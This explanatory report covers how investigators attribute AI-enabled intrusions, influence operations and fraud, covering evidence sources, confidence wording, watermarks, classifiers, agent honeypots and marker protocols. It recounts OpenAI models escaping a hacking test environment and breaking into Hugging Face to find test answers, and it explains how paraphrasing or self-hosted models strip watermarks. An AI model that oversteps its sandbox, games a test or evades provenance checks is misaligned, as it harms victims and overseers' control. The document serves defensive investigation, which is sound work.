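# Attribution of AI-Enabled Attacks and Who Can Act on It

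## What attribution means and who takes part in it

Attribution is the work of finding out who is responsible for an attack. The word also refers to the resulting judgement, reasoned and made with a stated degree of confidence, that a particular account, machine, person, organisation or state was responsible. Almost every response to an attack, from closing an account to imposing sanctions, depends on such a judgement. AI has changed attribution because attackers now use AI models to do much of their work, and the companies that run those models keep records of a kind that investigators did not have before.

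Suppose a freight company in Rotterdam finds that its customer database has been copied. Its logs show a login on Sunday night with a warehouse clerk's password, followed by four hours of commands entered faster than anyone could type. Whenever a command failed, a corrected version followed within two seconds. The intruder also left behind a summary of every folder, with headings. The company's security staff reasonably conclude that the intruder was an AI agent, meaning an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions on its own. They still don't know who was responsible for the attack.

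In a hypothetical attack, an observer who could see everything would find that the commands came from a rented server in Finland. The agent on that server used a commercial AI model through the account of a design studio in Ohio. Without the studio's knowledge, a thief had copied its API key, the secret string that lets a program use a model at the account holder's expense. The person who started the agent is 23, lives in a third country, and works for a small security contractor. The contractor's best client is a ministry that pays for shipping data and does not ask where it comes from.

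An attack can be attributed to an account, a machine, a person, an organisation or a state. A statement about who did it means little until it is clear which of these levels it concerns. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes three levels: the machine, the human being at the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. In its hypothetical example, a hacker in a Russian crime group attacks a US military computer. Two weeks earlier, the head of the group had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service, who mentioned that he was having trouble with something at that site. They did not talk about hacking, and nobody gave an order. Whether Russia is responsible is then largely a question of law and policy, which further study of the computers will not settle.

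The account should now be a separate level of attribution, because a model provider (the company that runs a model for customers and holds the logs of its use) can act on it at once. Which level matters depends, as Lin says, on what the decision-maker wants to do. A provider that wants to stop the agent needs to identify only the account, while a prosecutor needs to identify a person. The Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026) reports that speakers at a Geneva workshop in May 2026 likewise stressed that attribution is not an end in itself. The participants were still discussing how much confidence is enough.

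### Three kinds of attack

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, usually to steal, spy or do damage. AI can look for weak points, write and repair the attack code, run commands inside the victim's network and sort what it finds there. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an espionage operation labelled GTG-20006, in which AI agents kept rebuilding the operation's malicious software until security products no longer detected it.

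An influence operation is an attempt to sway what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. In the operations covered here, the operators use AI to write and translate the material and to invent the people who supposedly wrote it. In one of Anthropic's cases, a French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites for audiences on six continents.

Fraud is deception for money, and AI mainly helps by keeping up conversations with far more victims than a human crew could manage. It can also fake a face or a voice. A China-based app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and Anthropic counted at least 25,000 people talking to them in two weeks of April 2026.

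Evidence can be strong at one level of attribution and absent at the next. In these cases, it tended to identify the operators but not any client or sponsor behind them. Shared hosting tied the 70 news sites to one account, and Anthropic traced the account to the agency. It could not confirm who the agency's clients were, though the output suggested a client with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. In Bangladesh, Anthropic found one person rotating through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in favour of the Awami League, a party out of power, but found no proof that the party had directed or paid for any of it. In an espionage operation in the Chinese province of Hunan, the investigators identified two of the operators as undergraduates. The documents the group collected matched the priorities of state intelligence, but Anthropic named no state sponsor.

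Tracing an attack can also go wrong at the first step. One hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, so the account records pointed to the keys' owners.

Investigators do not always have to work through the levels in order. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the example of an air raid, in which a country can recognise another country's jets by their type and flight path without learning any pilot's name. Hackers show no such visible signs of who they work for, so investigators of intrusions often have to find an individual first and work back up to the organisation.

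### Who sees what

Nobody in the Rotterdam case sees the whole chain, which is normal. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. Attribution is hard because different parties hold different parts of the evidence. The victim sees what the agent did, but nothing in those traces identifies the model provider or the account. The provider logs every request to the model, with its time and account, but does not see what the agent did with the replies. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, attribution came only after the two companies connected their separate investigations. If the attacker runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on their own hardware, no provider has a log.

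| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Logs of the break-in, messages and calls received, software left behind | Who holds the account, server or phone number at the other end |
| Model provider | Requests and replies, times, login and payment details for each account | What the agent did outside the model; any use of other companies' models or of self-run ones |
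| Social platform | Posts, logins, devices, links between accounts | Which model wrote the posts; who paid for them |
| Internet host or access provider | Which customer rented a server or used an address at a given time | The content of encrypted traffic; the real customer behind false papers |
| Bank | The account holder's identity documents, payments in and out | The conversation that led the victim to pay; the money's path after it leaves for other banks or cryptocurrency |
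| Telephone company | Numbers, times and lengths of calls, subscriber details | Whether a voice was synthetic; the true caller behind a faked number |
| Security firm | Traces from many customers' networks, which it can compare | Account records at other companies; attacks on organisations that are not its customers |
| Police | Whatever a court order or a seized device yields | Records abroad, without foreign help; records that a company has already deleted |
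| Intelligence service | Intercepted communications, informants and satellite images, on top of technical traces | Much of what private companies log, unless they share it |

Each row summarizes a good deal of work. Lin describes the steps from an internet address to a name. Public registers list the internet company that holds the address. Police then need a legal order to make that company name the subscriber who was using the address at the time. The company may not know, because it kept the relevant logs only briefly or because many of its customers share one address. Even if it can name the subscriber, that person may not be the attacker. In Lin's scenario, the subscriber is an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas whose hijacked computer relayed the attack.

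Companies also see operations at different stages, especially influence operations. Anthropic can sometimes observe one while the people running it are still planning it and writing the material, but loses sight of it once it goes live. A social platform usually notices it only when the posts are already circulating. Neither company can see the whole operation alone, so Anthropic supplements what it sees with public reporting and data from other companies.

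### Likelihood and confidence

Investigators who have gathered all this still need to say how sure they are, by stating likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is how probable a judgement is, as in "It is likely that the contractor's employee ran the agent." Confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are, usually given as low, moderate or high, as in "Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests on one informant."

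The likelihood that an attribution is correct is different from the confidence behind that estimate. If a laboratory has tossed a coin ten thousand times and got heads about half the time, the best estimate for heads is about even, as it is for a coin from a stranger's pocket. But confidence is lower for the stranger's coin, because a few more tosses could change that estimate a lot and would hardly change the laboratory's. For anyone who has to act on an attribution, low confidence is a reason to look for more evidence if there is time, while high confidence in an even chance means that waiting will probably not help.

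*Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to explain both kinds of uncertainty. It also forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Researchers at the National Intelligence University report that senior officials' questions showed they were confused by sentences that contained both.

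Companies do not have to follow these rules, so their wording needs careful reading. Anthropic states "with high confidence" that four accounts supplied material to Russian state media. It writes only that its attribution of GTG-20006 is "consistent with public reporting" linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The second phrase is much weaker because it gives neither a likelihood nor a confidence level, and many explanations can be consistent with the same facts.

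### Threat reports and the names in them

Most public attributions appear in threat reports, in which a company or agency describes an attack or a group, including its targets, its methods and sometimes who the publisher thinks was responsible. Companies choose what to publish. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones it found, so they are poor evidence of what ordinary misuse looks like.

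A typical report lists indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other organisations can search for on their own systems. Rid and Buchanan, following an earlier study, divide them into three sorts. Some are single facts, such as an internet or email address. Others are calculated, such as a file's hash, a fingerprint that stays the same as long as the file does. The rest are patterns of behaviour, such as a certain style of deceptive email to junior staff followed by remote logins to other machines. These patterns overlap with tradecraft, an attacker's habitual tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), including the tools they favour. Attackers can change an address in minutes, but their habits tend to last longer, so analysts rely on habits when they ask whether two attacks have the same author.

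When enough of these traces overlap, analysts group the activity into a cluster, which they believe has one source even if they can't yet say who it is. The labels can be confusing because different firms may name the same group differently. Axios' *Cyber firms explain their ongoing hacker group name game* (2022) gives the example of a Russian espionage group that the security firm Mandiant called APT29, CrowdStrike called Cozy Bear and Microsoft called Nobelium. Microsoft has since switched to Midnight Blizzard. If Anthropic's match is right, GTG-20006 is a fifth label for at least part of the same group.

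Marketing may partly explain why firms use different names, but there is also a sound reason. Each firm sees different victims, keeps its own data, and decides for itself how much overlap it requires before merging two clusters, so one firm may count as a single campaign what another counts as two. The names are therefore not exact synonyms, and a reader who treats them as such may apply a conclusion about one set of attacks to another. In 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike agreed to map their names onto each other, and CrowdStrike reported that they had sorted out the names of more than 80 groups. Each firm keeps its own naming system under the agreement, according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike, Microsoft aim to eliminate confusion in threat group attribution*. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* objected that the field still has no shared public naming system independent of any vendor.

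### The layers of an investigation

Rid and Buchanan argued that attribution is a process, carried out by many people with different skills, that reduces uncertainty without removing it, though people often talk about it as a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They divide the work into three layers. On the technical layer, which they also call tactical, investigators ask how the attack worked, including how the intruder got in, with what code and through which servers. On the operational layer, analysts ask what sort of attack it was and what sort of attacker could have prepared it, and they test competing explanations. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and political leaders ask who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond.

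The layers describe the work investigators do to reach the kinds of answer that the levels of attribution describe. Investigators need not start with the bottom layer. An informant's tip may come first, and technicians can use it to decide where to look.

Uncertainty tends to grow as attribution moves from how an intruder got in to who was responsible and why. Logs may leave little doubt about the method of entry, but they rarely contain a motive. A wider range of sources, which intelligence officers call aperture, helps with the harder questions. Rid and Buchanan's example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government and university networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators could attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after they combined computer forensics with intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images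 of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment.

AI affects the technical layer most directly. Several of the clues that Rid and Buchanan describe are traces of human habit, such as Spanish slang in a piece of malware, typing errors in common commands, or servers that Chinese officers switched off at lunchtime and at weekends. An AI agent makes few typing errors, works in almost any language and needs no breaks. Rid and Buchanan warned that attackers could fake such clues, but now the clues may disappear without anybody trying to hide them.

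At the operational layer, AI has made it harder to infer who is behind an attack from the skill it required. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was so hard to build that few governments could have done it, which shortened the list of suspects. Anthropic now writes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", and its evidence includes a lone hacktivist who got inside at least 14 organisations. That goes too far as a general rule, because Stuxnet's developers needed real centrifuges to test it on, and an AI model does not supply those. Anthropic itself still relies on tradecraft and targeting when it links GTG-20006 to Russia. But for attacks that need only software and patience, skill has lost most of its value as evidence of who is responsible.

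Despite these losses, attackers' conversations with an AI model can provide evidence about their organisation and purpose, which malware seldom contains. Iranian operators hid behind foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that mask a user's location), but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Together with public sources, those conversations let Anthropic name the institutions behind three operations. Such evidence exists only when the attacker uses a provider that keeps logs.

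AI changes the questions on the strategic layer least. It is as hard as before to decide whether a ministry is responsible for data that it bought without asking questions. But the answer now matters more. In Anthropic's view, the main difference between state-backed and criminal attackers is now intent rather than skill, and technical evidence is worst at establishing intent.

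## Establishing that AI was used, and which model

Before investigators can get help from an AI developer, they need reason to think that the attacker used AI, and some idea of whose model it was. If the freight company in Rotterdam asks the wrong provider, or if the intruder was an ordinary script, the provider will find nothing in its logs. Claims that an attacker used AI are often wrong or based on little evidence.

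In a well-known example, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of attacks in 2023 and 2024 that used ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The paper, from MIT's Sloan business school and the security company Safe Security, covered 2,811 attacks, of which 2,272 were by groups that it described as users of AI. That total includes all 815 attacks by the LockBit gang, whether or not AI played any part in them.

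Even the claim that these groups used AI had weak support. The paper cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, but Gooding (2025) pointed out that none of them mentions AI. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. After security researchers objected, MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in November 2025. According to Techzine, Siegel said a revised version was in progress. Techzine also reported concern about a conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board.

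A gang may use a chatbot to draft emails for one attack and no AI for the next. Investigators therefore have to establish, for each attack, whether the attackers used AI and what they used it for.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice. Readers cannot see it, but anyone with the right secret key can test for it. Google uses a method called SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic based Claude's watermark on it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains how SynthID-Text works.

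A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and draws one at random. SynthID-Text changes only the draw. It uses the secret key and the last four tokens to compute a score of 0 or 1 for every candidate. Without the key, these scores look random. It then draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The full method is a knockout tournament with new scores in each round, and Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

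Suppose there is only one round and the next word is equally likely to be "grey" or "overcast". Half the time, both draws give the same word, and its score averages 0.5. When the draws differ, the winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, so its score averages 0.75. Overall, the chosen word's score averages 0.625, compared with 0.5 without the watermark. Neither word becomes more common in the long run, because the scores change with the preceding words.

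The detector recomputes the scores and checks whether their average is higher than chance would explain. Over 200 choices like this one, marked text would total about 125 and unmarked text about 100. A detector that flags every text totaling at least 117 would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts and catch almost 90% of marked ones. With only 20 choices, a test with the same false-positive rate would catch fewer than 10% of marked texts.

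Real text contains many words for which the model had no real alternative, and those carry no signal. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) cites "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Measured detection rates are therefore lower than in the earlier example. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, ran a small test with 30 marked texts per method. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported OpenAI's results for its own watermark.

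| Source and watermark | Text tested | Marked text caught | Unmarked text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text | Prose, 200 tokens | 39% | 1% |
| Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text | Prose, 400 tokens | 56–59% | 1% |
| Tamim and Khan, SynthID-Text | Unedited answers to 15 prompts | 20% | 5.4% (paraphrased human writing) |
| Rijo, OpenAI's watermark | 200 tokens | About 80% | 1% (target) |
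| Rijo, OpenAI's watermark | After a quarter of the words changed | 17% | 1% (target) |

These rates depend heavily on the model and the settings. Tamim and Khan's detector returned "uncertain" for 80% of the watermarked texts. The SynthID-Text figures also don't show how well the watermark works in Claude or Gemini, because outsiders cannot inspect the versions that Anthropic and Google run.

Computer code is much harder to identify than prose. Given one marked and one unmarked program, Nemecek and colleagues' detector would pick the marked one 55 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Code leaves the model few free choices, and most of the test programs were short. This is a problem for intrusion investigators, because much of their evidence is code.

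An attacker can also remove the watermark by having a second model rewrite the text. In Tamim and Khan's test, the watermark disappeared from 58 of 59 rewrites of texts that the SynthID-Text detector had caught. They cite a larger 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, in which moderate paraphrasing cut detection of SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%, and a single pass through ChatGPT cut detection to below 30% for every method. In *VOW* (2026), none of the newer schemes tested stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing.

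Someone who runs an open-weight model doesn't need to paraphrase to avoid the watermark. SynthID-Text is applied when each token is drawn and leaves the model unchanged, so whoever runs the model can switch it off. Some text from commercial models is unmarked too. Rijo reports that businesses using OpenAI's models through its API get marked text only if they ask for it. Claude models released since 2 August 2026 mark all their text, and Anthropic has added marking to many older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that on six of those older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the randomness settings.

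Finding a mark can mislead investigators too. If a propagandist has Claude translate a genuine newspaper article, the translation carries Claude's mark although a journalist wrote the story. A mark can also pass from one model to another. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a watermark developed at Meta, showed that a model trained on marked text picks up a detectable trace of the mark. An investigator who found that trace might go to the company that created the mark, even though its model was not used in the attack.

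### What a flagged post is worth

Suppose investigators have collected 10,000 posts about an election, and 200 of them come from model X. A detector correctly flags 90% of those, or 180 posts. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800, or 98 posts. About 35% of the 278 flagged posts therefore did not come from model X, even though the detector's false positive rate is only 1%.

Editing makes this worse. If the detector caught only 17% of model X's posts, the rate in OpenAI's test when a quarter of the words were changed, it would find 34 of the 200 and still wrongly flag the same 98 others, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

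The result also depends on how common model X's posts are in the collection. If 2,000 of the 10,000 posts had come from model X, the original detector would have flagged 1,800 of them and 80 others, and 96% of its flags would have been right. So it helps to narrow the collection first, for example to accounts that already seem connected. Investigators can also test all the posts from one account together, since a single post is often much shorter than 200 tokens.

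The detector can wrongly link a text to a model (false attribution) or wrongly rule the model out (false exclusion), and these errors have different consequences for whoever sets its threshold. *Watermarking* (2026) describes a way to set a separate limit for each. An investigator looking for leads can tolerate quite a lot of false attribution, but a platform that closes accounts based on a flag should tolerate very little.

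### Images, recordings and signed credentials

A watermark in an image or recording is a set of changes to the pixels or sound that are too small for people to notice. OpenAI puts Google's SynthID watermark in its images and, since 31 July 2026, in audio made with supported OpenAI tools. Anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF to an OpenAI page that checks for signs that OpenAI's tools processed it. Google's other SynthID partners include Apple, NVIDIA and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

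A content credential is a signed note in a file's metadata. It follows C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software that makes an image records what it did, computes a fingerprint of the image and signs both with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the note and whether the image has changed since. A valid signature is strong evidence, because a forger would have to steal the signing key or trick the signer.

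But credentials are easily lost. A screenshot doesn't carry the original file's credential, and converting or re-saving a file can also remove it. OpenAI uses both credentials and watermarks because a credential holds more information but a watermark, as OpenAI explains, can survive a screenshot. Compression, cropping or added noise can damage a watermark, and OpenAI warns that an audio clip may be too short to test. A file may still come from AI even if a check finds neither a watermark nor a credential.

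Cloned voices and synthetic videos are hard to trace for the same reasons. Investigators can first check for a watermark, which some companies add. If they find none, they can compare the recording with samples from known generators, which may leave different small flaws in the sound or picture. A telephone line removes much of the detail this comparison needs, and victims of fraudulent calls often have no recording.

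Establishing that a voice is fake is often easier than finding out which tool made it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes videos from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian influence campaign, in which the voices matched those of real journalists so closely that Google's analysts suspected voice cloning. Even a close match can identify only the journalist whose voice was copied, not the company whose software copied it.

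### Text and code without a mark

When text has no watermark, investigators can try a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell human writing from AI writing, or one model's writing from another's. It picks up on writing habits. For example, Anthropic mentions that AI models often use the word "quietly".

Classifiers have a poor record. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because it was not accurate enough. Nemecek and colleagues also cite research in which classifiers wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often, because they treat predictable wording as a sign of AI and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. Paraphrasing the text or asking the model for a different style can also defeat a classifier.

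Identifying the model is even harder than establishing that AI was used. A classifier trained on five models will normally choose one of those five, even if a sixth wrote the text. Developers replace their models every few months, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to write differently. A classifier's high score on samples from known models is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on an attack in which the model is unknown. Its result may help investigators decide which provider to ask first, but it is too weak to support an accusation.

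Malware sometimes contains better evidence. PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones, sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite model and carries out the taps that the model sends back. The prompt is in the malware's code and the request specifies the model, so investigators don't need a classifier to tell that AI was used. If they also recover the API key, Google can look for the account it belongs to.

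Comments in code can reveal AI use without identifying the model. Russia-linked hackers used CANFAIL against Ukrainian organisations, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found comments in its code marking certain blocks as having no function. The blocks were probably there to hide the harmful parts. A human programmer would be unlikely to label code meant as camouflage, but a model prompted to write filler might well add comments identifying it.

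### Google's finding about a criminal exploit

Google relied on similar clues when it reported, in May 2026, the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Criminal groups had planned to use this one on a large scale, but Google alerted the maker and may have stopped them in time.

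The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The attacker still needed a valid username and password.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find and weaponize the flaw. The script contained many tutorial-style comments, detailed help menus, textbook formatting and a made-up score on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The type of flaw also suggested AI use. A developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the two-factor rule. Conventional scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe input and tend to miss such contradictions, whereas a language model can read the code and work out what the developer intended.

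The made-up score is probably the best of these clues, because a criminal has little reason to grade an exploit that nobody else is supposed to know about. It is good evidence that a model wrote the script. The evidence that a model found the flaw is weaker, since human experts find such contradictions too, and one of them could have found this one and then asked a model to write the code. Google's "high confidence" covers both claims, but is easier to justify for the writing than for the discovery.

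Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, and it named no other model, so the finding gave investigators no provider to approach.

### Recognising an AI agent

Speed is the most obvious sign that an intruder is an AI agent, but ordinary scripts are fast too. The quick corrections in the Rotterdam logs are stronger evidence. After a failed command, a simple script would repeat it or stop, and a person would need longer to work out what had gone wrong. However, an attacker can tell an agent to pause between commands. Many companies also run their own agents, which may behave similarly.

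Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect hostile agents to vary their methods so much that any recognisable pattern soon goes out of date. They recommend honeypots designed for agents. A honeypot is a decoy system that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so any activity there is suspicious. To distinguish an agent from a person, the owner could plant a file that instructs the reader to run a harmless command. Most human intruders would ignore the instruction, but an agent might treat it as part of its task and obey at once.

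A well-protected agent would also ignore the instruction, so a lack of response does not rule out an agent. It is also too early to give an error rate for the method. In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues were still urging operators of existing honeypots to start collecting data on agents.

Even when investigators confirm that an attacker used an AI agent, more than one provider may be involved. One operator used both Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The operator directed every stage, so signs of AI in an intrusion do not show that the AI acted on its own.

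### Marking laws

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a way that machines can detect. Systems on the market before that date got a transition period. Businesses that use AI to make deepfakes, or to write published text on matters of public interest, must separately label that content. Scammers will ignore the labeling requirement, but providers can add their marks without the user's cooperation.

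About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Each provider currently tests only for its own mark, so an investigator with a suspicious text has to try one detector after another. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Anthropic's text detector is open only to selected organisations, including police and regulators. OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

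California's law, SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Large providers must include a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the AI system and the time of creation, and that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". They must also offer a free detection tool.

Neither law requires the mark to identify the user. Anthropic says that nobody can trace its watermark to a person, an organisation or a conversation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could build a watermark that does identify the customer. It could give each customer a separate key and check which one matches a text, or hide an account number in the pattern. Outsiders cannot check which system a provider uses unless it lets them audit its keys. If all customers share one key, a match with Claude's watermark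 leaves every Claude user as a possible source, and only the provider's logs can narrow that down.

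## Tracing the use of a model to an account

A provider can use its logs to trace the use of a model to one account, if somebody can tell it what to look for. Chocron and colleagues assume that the logs also link each request to a session, which is a continuous run of requests such as a conversation or an attempt at a task. They also assume that the provider keeps the logs only for a limited time. Providers usually also hold payment details, the network addresses that requests came from, and sign-up data such as an email address and a phone number.

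The provider can learn a lot about what happens inside a victim's network, even though it can't watch an agent at work there. An agent normally has to send the result of each command back to the model to get its next step. If the Rotterdam intruder listed the freight company's folders, the folder names probably went to the provider, and they may still be in its logs under the Ohio design studio's account.

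### Which accounts belong together

An attacker who loses one account often has others, so investigators try to find every account that the same person or group controls. Accounts paid for with the same card probably have the same owner, unless the card is stolen. A shared network address is weaker evidence, because thousands of people can share one address through a VPN or a university.

Sign-up data is easy to fake. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation in Anthropic's September 2026 report, created accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces. Its bots signed up through home internet connections, with browser profiles that imitated different devices. It used paid services to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. The operation also lured people to fake verification sites that passed their details on to the real sites, and then took over the verified sessions. Even an account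 with a verified identity may therefore lead to an innocent person.

Prompts and files are often better evidence, because attackers need them for their work. The group in Hunan saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that its agents could resume a campaign where they had left off. The rarer the material two accounts share, the more strongly it links them. Two accounts that load the same private target list are almost certainly part of the same operation. But two strangers who download PentAGI, a public framework for running hacking agents, may send a model nearly identical instructions.

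Inferring an operator's working hours from activity logs takes more care than it used to. Some of the Hunan group's agents kept looking for software flaws while their owners were away, and 13 others collected documents on a schedule, so the busiest hours in the log may reveal little about when anyone was at a desk. In the Russian espionage operation GTG-20006, the human operator stepped in mainly to change the instructions that drove the automated work. The times of such changes are better evidence of a person's working hours, though working hours at best suggest a time zone.

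Investigators can also group accounts by methods and aims alone. Anthropic found several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to leak it unless the victim pays. Each cluster seemed to use its own tools and routines, but Anthropic judged from their approaches and objectives that they were part of one operation. Similar approaches and objectives are weaker evidence than the shared tools and servers in Hunan, since many criminals steal data and demand money for it.

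### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, but according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model had powered the agent. The attacker could have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used an open-weight one. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

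Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and they had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face had plenty of evidence about what the intruder did, but little that pointed to an owner. The agent worked from many short-lived computing environments and passed its commands through public services that anyone could use. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets rather than anything a human attacker could sell. As a clue to motive, that fits a model looking for test answers, but it also fits a curious security researcher.

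The two companies were in contact before either knew that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it approached Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account.

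The credentials alone would not have proved a connection, because two intruders can obtain the same leaked password. OpenAI writes only that this match made a connection possible. But all three matches together are hard to explain as coincidence, and OpenAI could check them against its own records of what the agents had done. The companies made the connection only because OpenAI happened to ask about the credentials.

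Accounts of the dates differ. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August and dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch about the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, also drawing on Reuters, dates the first signs inside OpenAI to the weekend of 18 and 19 July. These versions are compatible if OpenAI noticed trouble on its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July. The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline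 seem to run from the weekend of the attack to OpenAI's public statement on 21 July.

That statement is harder to reconcile with the later accounts. Right after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally", which a reader could easily misread as meaning that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* likewise reports that OpenAI learned of the link only when it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. The later dates are a better basis for judging how well OpenAI supervised its models.

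After OpenAI was named, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed it had no malicious intent. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

### Marking what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigation can solve single cases like this one. But they worry that each case takes a separate inquiry across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents much faster than investigators can complete these inquiries. They propose a protocol that gives the provider something specific to search for.

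An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content, here called a marker (Chocron and colleagues call it a canary), where the agent will read it. The authority records when the agent reads the marker and asks each participating provider to search sessions active around that time. If the marker reached a model, it is in a provider's log, linked to an account. A provider that finds a match can act on it or pass it on for legal proceedings.

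A marker is easy to place when the agent accepts messages, because a fraud victim, or an officer writing in the victim's place, can include it in the next reply. Placing one is harder when the agent chooses its own path. If it is working through a company's computers one by one, the defenders can put marked files on machines it has not reached yet and set an alarm that records when it opens one. If they guess its path wrongly, they learn nothing, but they do not implicate anyone.

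The simplest marker is an exact string, such as the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19 or an unusual filename. The provider searches only for that text. A victim who discovers the attack too late to plant a marker may still have one, because any long string will work if the agent read it and nobody else is likely to have sent it to a model at that time. The freight company in Rotterdam could supply its oddest folder names and the four hours in question.

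Exact strings are easily altered or lost, however. Speech recognition may mishear a code that a victim reads out over the phone, and a long-running agent may summarise its earlier messages. An attacker can also put a program between the agent and the model to reword everything that comes in.

Chocron and colleagues propose marking the meaning instead of the wording. The mark can be a caller's angry tone, habit of returning to a certain subject or tendency to answer questions with questions, or it can be a web page's purpose, layout and style. The provider uses a classifier to look for these properties, which tend to survive rewording. An attacker who strips them out risks removing information that the agent needs. For example, a scam agent is less effective if it can't tell whether its victim is angry.

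### The m-of-k rule and false matches

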